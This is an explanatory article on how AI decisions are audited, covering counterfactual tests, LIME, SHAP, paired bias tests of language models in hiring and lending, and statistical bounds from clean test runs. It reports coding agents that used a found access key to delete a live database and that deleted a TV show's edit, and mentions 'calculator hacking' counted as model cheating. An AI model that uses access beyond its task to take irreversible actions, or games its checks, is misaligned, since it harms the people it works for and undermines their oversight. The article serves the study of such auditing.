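# Testing how AI systems reach their decisions, before and during deployment

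## What does it mean to understand an AI system's decision?

AI systems score loan applicants, rank job candidates, flag families to child-welfare workers, answer questions and, when they run as agents, carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each of these outputs is a decision in the sense that it settles or changes something. Developers, auditors and regulators test such systems to see how often they are right and to find out why they decide as they do. To find out why, they vary the inputs and watch the output, read the reasons a system gives, examine the numbers inside it, or reconstruct a decision from records. An audit is a systematic check of this kind against a stated claim, expectation or standard.

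In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He had no record of missed payments. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it didn't have to justify its decision, then said it had based the decision on a statistical credit score. Nobody had looked at his income. The scoring system awarded points for gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence, depending on how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

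In April 2026 a coding agent, a language model set up to read, write and run code by itself, was doing a routine task at a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent (the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus) came across an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database. Mallett (2026) adds in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent afterwards produced an apology. These sources are a blog post and a news item rather than an engineer's post-mortem, so the details are provisional.

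### Three questions inside "why"

One good explanation of why the man did not get his loan is that he was male and spoke Finnish. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This explanation is about inputs, and we can find it with a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes.

Changing one trait at a time may not identify a single reason for a decision, and it can miss traits that counted against the applicant. Suppose a loan requires 50 points, and the system adds 5 points for being a woman and 6 for speaking Swedish. A man with 46 points who doesn't speak Swedish would get the loan if either trait were changed, so neither is *the* reason he was refused. If he had 40 points, changing his gender would bring him to 45 and changing his language would bring him to 46. Both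 tests would come back negative, even though the same points counted against him and changing both traits at once would bring him to 51. A tester would miss this if they saw only the "yes" or "no" decision and not the score.

Another answer describes the computation, the steps that turned those inputs into that output. For the scorecard, the only steps are looking up the points, adding them, and comparing the total with the pass mark. For the agent, the computation is a vast amount of arithmetic, repeated for every fragment of text the model produced. "There was a key in the code" may be a correct answer about inputs, but it doesn't explain what inside the model led from finding the key to using it.

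We can also explain a decision by the choices people made in data, training and design. Somebody built the Finnish scorecard from population statistics, and the lender decided it didn't need to ask about income. At PocketOS, somebody left a working key where the agent could read it. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an incident in October 2026 in which an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Most coverage of the incident gives the same kind of explanation. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A producer who knows this can identify that access as one thing to change, without knowing what happened inside the model.

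None of these answers can replace the others. For example, a perfect trace of the scorecard's arithmetic would not show why the scorecard didn't include income.

### Readable and opaque models

How hard the computation question is depends on the kind of model. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems partly by whether anyone can inspect their logic. Among the readable ones is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each fact about a case (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a fixed number, its coefficient (b₁, b₂ and so on), adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

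p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

A computer finds the coefficients by fitting them to past records. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, but an auditor can read it. If the coefficient for some fact were 0.7, that fact would roughly double a family's odds of the bad outcome, whatever else was true of the family.

A neural network also learns numbers from data and multiplies and adds them, but it does so in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear step (commonly, turning negative numbers into zero), and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. Because of the nonlinear step, the effect of one input depends on which units the other inputs have switched on, so no single weight shows how much a fact counts. Anyone with the weights can print an exact and complete description of the system, but no line in it shows why an applicant failed.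 Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of Amazon's abandoned résumé screener, which learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that referred to women's colleges or sports. The bias lay in many weak signals together, not in a single rule.

Readability is a matter of degree, since even a regression is too complex for a person to follow when it has thousands of variables. A rule can also be readable without its effects being obvious. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a hand-written rule that declines benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months is easy to read, but may still discriminate against women who take maternity leave. Finding out whether it does requires running it on real people's data.

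Language models add a complication because users can ask them for reasons, but nothing guarantees that the reply reflects the basis of the decision. This applies to the apology at PocketOS, which was also output from a language model.

### What the tester can get at

Opacity is easy to confuse with lack of access. The Finnish scorecard was about as readable as a model can be, but the applicant never saw it. A researcher who downloads an open language model has all of its weights, yet the model is still opaque. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. The table gives one example of what each kind permits and one of what it excludes. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

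| Access | What the tester has | Allows, for example | Rules out, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the tester's choice and the resulting outputs | Counterfactual tests | Studying a content filter separately from the model behind it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Using those probabilities to steer a search for failures | With probabilities alone, retraining the model to bring out dormant abilities |
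| White-box | Weights and activations, with freedom to run and modify the model | Looking for a particular concept in the activations | Without further documents, checking how developers gathered the training data |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a design decision | Without access to the model as well, trying a new input |

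Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

Black-box access roughly corresponds to the question about inputs, white-box access to the question about computation, and outside-the-box access to the question about people's choices. The correspondence is only approximate because Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations built from inputs and outputs alone often get the causal relationships wrong. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to outside testing. They treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit because they hold that the evidence it produces can be attributed to the system itself beyond doubt. They grant that it cannot reveal whether developers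 followed best practice or what they intended. How much more access an auditor needs is disputed.

### From a test result to accountability

People often want explanations of AI decisions so that somebody can be held to account, but accountability takes more than an explanation. Writers on AI have adopted a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens therefore holds that transparency is not enough, because a company can publish everything without having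 to answer to anyone.

In the loan case, the parts came one at a time. When the applicant asked for reasons, the company brushed him off because he had no power to judge or penalize it. He went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who could ask questions and did so for more than a year. The ombudsman took the matter to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which in 2018 found discrimination and prohibited the practice, backed by a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The finding that a woman would have got the loan was important evidence, but it didn't by itself oblige anyone to act.

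Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information, which forums must then understand, use and apply. Applying it requires a standard, which a test does not supply. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the cases where it wrongly marked people as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each racial group. ProPublica and the developer were using different measures of fairness, and more testing would not have settled which one a court should adopt.

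It can also be unclear who the actor is. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes a forum that questions a party responsible for the AI, and holds that accountability requires a sanction. In the Finnish loan case, the responsible party was the lender. In the deleted database case, it could be the startup, the maker of the coding tool or the developer of the model, since each controlled part of what happened. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.

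### Who is asking

Bovens observes that different forums want different information and judge it by different criteria. The same is true of people who ask why an AI system made a particular decision.

A developer wants to know where a fault comes from and what change will remove it. Finding out can require all three kinds of answer. Developers are usually best placed to get them because, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal audit teams typically have white-box access, while outside researchers and users have only black-box access.

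The person affected by a decision wants to know which facts in their case determined it, whether those facts are right, and whether there is anything to contest. They typically have only one input, their own application, and one output, the decision. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that Finland's data protection regulator ordered Svea Ekonomi to tell a complainant what logic its automated decisions followed, what part that logic played, and what the consequences were for the applicant.

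Regulators look at many decisions across many firms. Accounts differ on whether Svea Ekonomi used its own scoring system or a supplier's, but Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), later reminded banks that they are responsible for lawful credit decisions in either case. In a later review, FIN-FSA (2026) did not need to run any model to find that some lenders had still not assessed whether their scoring criteria were lawful under equality legislation.

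A court asks whether a particular decision broke a rule and, if so, whether anything excuses it. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) reconstructs how the Finnish tribunal did this. The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that such an assessment concerns the individual's own credit behaviour, history, income and assets, and cannot rest solely on a model built from other people's behaviour. It ruled out gender altogether but allowed that age might be acceptable for young applicants. It found that using language divided people along ethnic lines without a compelling justification, and that the lender had not shown that living in a certain area revealed anything about an individual resident's ability to repay. The ruling depended mainly on which variables the lender used, what difference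 they made and what it had left out, and very little on the arithmetic.

### Before release and in use

The tribunal was looking back at a real refusal. Much AI testing happens earlier, before there are any real decisions to look at, and has to work from a guess about how people will use the system. Diakopoulos separates the two on this basis: audits before deployment rely on tests that reflect expected use, and audits after deployment examine what the system actually did. (A tester can of course also put made-up cases to a system already in service.)

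Only testing before release can prevent the first harm, and for rare or very dangerous situations it would be reckless to wait for a real example. But testers have to guess what conditions the system will meet. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers often test a model alone and then place it among data feeds, other software and people. The population changes, users adapt to the system's outputs, and some find uses that nobody planned for. Companies can also build a product to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Someone reviewing the PocketOS failure can start from the fact that there was a live key in the code during a routine job, but a tester would have had to imagine that situation in advance.

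Testing a system in use has its own difficulties. An auditor must decide which uses count as reasonable, and an average across teachers writing lesson plans and programmers writing software may not describe either group. Sometimes the right answer can never be known. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. When an audit finds a fault, the system is already in use, and there may be no time to retrain it from scratch. Audits also depend on records, and FIN-FSA's 2026 review found that some lenders did not keep the documents behind a credit assessment even for as long as the loan lasted.

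## What can be learned by changing inputs and watching outputs?

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, whether an applicant's income is high and whether their credit history is long, and returns a probability of approval. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| The applicant has | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | Refuse |
| High income only | 0.6 | Approve |
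| Long credit history only | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Both | 0.9 | Approve |

A tester who can't see inside the model can still fill in this table by running the model on inputs and recording the outputs. Real models have too many possible inputs to fill in every row, so testers fill in some of the rows and summarize them. The methods below differ in which rows they use and how they summarize them.

Even with two inputs, how much income matters depends on credit history. A high income adds 0.4 for someone with a short credit history and 0.6 for someone with a long one.

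### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester repeats a counterfactual test on thousands of applications, submitting each in two versions that differ in one trait. The difference in approval rates between the two sets of versions is the trait's average effect on those applications.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Models are easier to test than employers because a tester can submit the same résumé under two names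 without the first answer affecting the second.

A tester who sees only approvals and refusals can miss an influence, as with the hypothetical scorecard in the previous section. In the loan example, a long history raises the probability by 0.1 or 0.3 but never moves an applicant across the 0.5 cutoff.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one decision

To run a paired test, the tester must already suspect a particular trait. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that needs no suspect. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates a complicated model near one case with a model simple enough to read:

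1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some features removed. For a text this means deleting words, and for a picture it means greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

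In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, the sum runs over the altered copies z, π(z) is the closeness weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

An applicant with both a high income and a long history has only four possible copies, the rows of the table. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives income a coefficient of 0.5 and history 0.2. If a copy with one fact removed counts half as much as the original, and the copy with both removed counts a quarter as much, the coefficients become 0.53 and 0.23. Income and history reinforce each other, so no linear model fits all four rows exactly, and the weights the tester chooses determine which rows it fits best.

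Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using. After the students saw the patches LIME had picked out in each picture, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The experiment was small, and it had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without seeing explanations. The flaw was also easy to see once the right patch was highlighted.

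Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will describe it well, although the tester can measure how bad the fit is. The explanation is also limited to the kinds of features it is built from. If a model labels pictures "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of important patches won't show that the tone is the reason.

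### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and several other methods have the same form. Each is a feature attribution: it starts from a base value and gives every feature an amount of credit, positive or negative, so that the total approximates the output. They then asked which way of dividing the credit meets three conditions:

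- The credits add up exactly to the output.
- A feature that is absent gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its credit does not fall.

Only one division meets all three. It is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee's version for models is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). With M features, the credit for feature i is

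φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are in place. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging over all the orders.

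For the applicant with both advantages, starting from an applicant with neither, there are two orders. If income comes first, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9, which gives income 0.4 and history 0.3. If history comes first, it goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.9, which gives history 0.1 and income 0.6. The averages are

income: (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5
history: (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

and they sum to 0.7, which is 0.9 minus 0.2. These are also the coefficients of the equal-weight linear fit. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values for any number of features, a method they call Kernel SHAP.

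The credits of 0.5 and 0.2 don't show that income and history add more together than they do separately. Income alone adds 0.4 and history alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when an applicant has both, and the Shapley value splits it equally. The credits also explain the probability rather than the decision. If we apply the formula to the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, income gets all the credit and history gets none.

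### Compared with whom?

These credits depend on the baseline, the case we compare against. Suppose we compare the same applicant with someone who has a high income but a short history and scores 0.6. The two differ only in history, so history gets 0.3 and income gets 0. If the baseline is instead a group, half like this person and half with neither advantage, we average the two sets of credits, and income and history get 0.25 each. Income got two and a half times as much credit as history under the first baseline, and now they get the same, although the model and the applicant haven't changed.

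The baseline matters even more to someone who has been refused. The applicant with a long history but not a high income scores 0.3. Compared with an applicant who has neither, history gets +0.1 and income gets zero, because neither applicant has a high income. This comparison gives the applicant no reason for the refusal. Compared with an approved applicant who has both, income gets −0.6, which is the whole difference between their scores.

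Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect in a model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club to predict the risk of default. They examined a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of 0.28 was too high for approval. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, so the main reason stayed the same, while the secondary reasons appeared only in the comparison with accepted applicants. Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately, for example by asking why the lender refused this application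 but accepted certain others.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this to lenders' reasons for refusing credit, comparing each refused applicant with applicants who passed. It warns that the contributions assigned to inputs can add up exactly even if the comparison group is wrong. Grouping related facts can also make the reasons too vague. If a refusal is attributed to the model's "revolving credit" group, the applicant still doesn't know whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

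For hiring, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends comparing a candidate with the most favoured group instead of the average candidate. One of its arguments, that an average baseline could register bias in a decision that used no protected information, seems mistaken, at least for tests that simply swap one value for another. If the model ignores a trait, swapping it changes nothing, and Merrick and Taly prove that such a trait gets zero credit under any baseline of this kind. The better argument is that the comparison shows whether a rejected candidate would have done better as a member of the favoured group, which is what the candidate would ask.

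The results also depend on how the tester fills in missing features. Most models cannot accept a blank, so "removing" a feature means substituting other values for it. Lundberg and Lee's definition substitutes values that usually occur with the remaining features. Merrick and Taly show the problem with this using a toy model that recommends people for jobs as furniture movers and uses only whether they are male. In the toy data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, Lundberg and Lee's definition gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. Substituting values from the whole pool of applicants, regardless of the remaining features, gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could be badly misled by the 0.05 scores. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several such variants,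 so the proof that the Shapley value is unique holds only once the tester has chosen what "removing a feature" means.

The way data is represented can change the explanation. In a lending example in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), age appears less important when the explanation uses age ranges instead of exact ages. A lender could use this to downplay age without changing its model.

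Computing exact Shapley values is usually impractical. A standard German credit dataset has 16 features, so finding one feature's exact value means measuring the effect of adding it to each of 32,768 possible sets of the others. Software therefore works from samples, and the results vary from run to run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on one credit refusal by a model trained on this dataset. One run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors, while the other gave savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

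That is an extreme case. On the German data, the leading factor usually stayed the same when Hwang and colleagues repeated the calculation with the same type of model. On a larger credit dataset, however, two runs produced different leading factors in 42.9% of comparisons. Someone given the result of a single run as the reason for a refusal would not know that another run might have produced a different one.

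### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed starting with the decision a person wanted and stating how the inputs would have to differ for the model to return it. They call this statement a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result.

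In the loan example, the applicant with a long history and low income scores 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for approval. Changing income alone raises the score to 0.9, so the explanation is "if your income had been high, we would have approved the loan". A short history and high income would also lead to approval, with a score of 0.6, but that means changing two inputs. The applicant learns that their low income prevented approval, but not that their long history counted in their favour or how far above the threshold a high income would put them.

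With many inputs, finding the smallest change takes a search. For an input x and a desired score y′, Wachter and colleagues look for a new input x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the second penalizes moving far from the original. The method raises λ until the score is close enough. The distance d is the sum of the changes in every feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, so that £1,000 of income doesn't count as a thousand times larger than one year of history. Minimizing this sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

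This kind of search can find combinations that testing one change at a time can miss. For example, the man with 40 points on the hypothetical scorecard needed a change of both gender and language.

A poor choice of distance can produce nonsense, however. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race. With a cruder distance, the search returned a race of 0.3, when only 0 and 1 were meaningful. After they restricted race to those two values, it returned a negative grade average. With the better distance and the restriction on race, the results made sense. For one Black student, the explanation was that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had both scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

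This is evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. Race may still have mattered if an explanation doesn't mention it, because the explanation describes only one set of changes that would produce a different result. For the white students in the same experiment, the search changed only the exam scores, even though the same model was using race.

The smallest change that would alter a decision may not be one that a person can make. The search for it treats inputs as independent, but in practice a higher income may require a new job, which could reset another input, such as time with the current employer. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

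### When the same input gives different outputs

The loan model returns 0.3 every time it is run on the same applicant. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks each fragment of its answer at random from a set of likely ones. If a model makes some error half the time, and a tester compares one answer from before editing the prompt with one from after, the error will appear in only one of the two answers half the time, even if the edit has no effect.

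The remedy is to sample many answers to both versions and compare how often each behaviour occurs. For answers harder to sort into yes and no, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the two sets by similarity of meaning and testing whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Testers can also turn off the random drawing by setting the "temperature" to zero. Paired tests then need fewer runs, but they show only one of the many answers users might get.

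Text also is not divided into separate fields, as a loan application is. Deleting a word can break a sentence, and replacing it may change the tone as well as the fact. A tester therefore has to change one part of the meaning, such as turning an athlete into a musician, and then check that nothing else in the prompt changed.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The pipeline runs a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question to detect the behaviour in a single response, and this question then stays fixed.

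An investigating agent then makes between 5 and 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE collects a new batch of responses, and another model answers the fixed question for each response. Finally, an independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. The cheaper investigations use 10 responses per batch instead of 30.

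In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. When the agent renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

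Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 26 to 1, but it could explain smaller changes. If the true rate is 50% both times, two batches of 30 will differ by 25 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. When Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into test questions, they counted an edit as having an effect only if the rate moved by at least 50 points.

The measured rates are more trustworthy than the explanations built on them. In the main runs, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged the behaviour, investigated it and acted as judge, so the judge was independent only in that it ran separately. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanations as ground truth, and use only the measured outcomes to evaluate tools that read a model's activations and to score models they trained to predict their own behaviour. The pipeline also skips rare behaviour. The renaming experiment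 shows what in the input caused Gemma's error, but not what happened inside the model.

### Paired tests of language models in hiring and lending

Gao and colleagues repeated the résumé experiments with 14 language models in place of employers. For real American job postings, they built 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview, and only pairs with different answers affect the measured gap. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, answered "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, somewhat larger than the 1.6 points in the later experiment on human employers.

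None of the 13 newer models favoured White names by a statistically significant margin. Four showed no clear gap, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave well reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence of how earlier models behaved.

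Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five current models about job applications, loans and emergency patients, again varying names. The models rated single cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four cases at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial biases to the rankings to test their method. It measured large biases accurately (0.48 for an added bias of 0.50) but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero, so the study may have missed small biases.

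Being listed first raised a candidate 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to the largest difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error of their own. When they reworded the instructions, a gap of 0.32 rating points seemed to appear between Black and White names. But they had attached the two groups of names to different applications, which a paired test is supposed to prevent, and the gap shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for this.

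An applicant's neighbourhood, like their name, can signal their race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and made a copy of each, replacing the area's figures with those for a mostly White area in the same city region. Four small open models then approved or refused both versions, and three of them refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies.

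The test has two limitations. The prompt stated the minority share of the population, which a lender might never do. The copies also included the new area's relative income, which Agarwal and colleagues matched to within 10% but did not hold fixed. An income difference that small seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 21 points.

Llama-3.1-8B was also the model that most strongly favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. A model can therefore favour a minority group in one paired test and disadvantage minority areas in another, when the task, the signal and the wording differ. An auditor who ran only the hiring test would have had no warning of the mortgage result.

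An auditor who counted only approvals would also have missed a difference in how the fourth model, Mistral-7B, explained its refusals. It treated the two versions almost equally in its decisions, but when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the minority-area version. This difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. Agarwal and colleagues also told the models to ignore the neighbourhood or to comply with fair-lending law, but these instructions did not consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

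## When is black-box testing enough, and when does it fail?

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who does such audits for a living, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| A system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get and see how the system treated actual people |
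| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, since a system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system passes consistently, preferably on several tests |
| Explanations made from outside are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so test for harm instead |
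| Results give little help with repairs | True, but repairs are for engineers, and an auditor who made them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil accepts that black-box auditors can't take a system apart, explain it reliably or say how to fix it, but she thinks their job is only to find out whether it harms people. Casper and colleagues also want audits to find dangers that haven't harmed anyone yet, such as dormant abilities that someone could bring out by retraining a model. So the dispute is partly about what an audit is for, and each reply works better for some systems and questions than for others.

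### Real decisions instead of invented inputs

O'Neil's reply about inputs is strongest for a system like a credit model that has run for years, makes one kind of decision and leaves a record of each one. The auditor doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because the records contain the inputs the system has received.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits of this kind, which measured whether an algorithm, such as one that advises on parole, favoured one group over another. They varied the quality of the data available to the auditors. Auditors with comprehensive data were very unlikely to overstate or understate a disparity, but those with incomplete data were more likely to understate it. Artificial datasets built to resemble the real ones also hid disparities. A disparity found in poor data is therefore worth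 taking seriously, but failing to find one in such data is much weaker evidence that none exists.

These audits need more than black-box access, though. O'Neil works from records that companies hand over, sometimes because a regulator insists, which is closer to outside-the-box access. Records also can't replace a counterfactual test. If a lender refused 40% of one group and 30% of another, the records show the gap, but different incomes may explain it. Someone has to run the model on altered applications to find out whether group membership itself changed any decisions.

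A new system has no records of real use, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried using records from the previous model. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained misbehavior, then repeated the count on real traffic after release.

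The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a test set of deliberately difficult prompts. It did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change, which it beat on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the model GPT-5.4. For one of these, a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, such as how the model's tools behaved, and much less to the age of the conversations.

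### What a clean result rules out

At a rate of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, a tester who read 3,000 randomly chosen replies would expect to find about one case and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. It is easy to read too much into finding none, but it is also easy to calculate which rates that result makes unlikely.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

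(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean tests, p is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, the result still allows up to about 1,000 failures daily. This is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and a flawless system would also have passed all 3,000 tests.

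*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" when no one in a trial has a particular side effect. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of tests for the first three rows below. The last two rows follow from the same formula.

| Clean tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible per million decisions |
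|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| about 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| about 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

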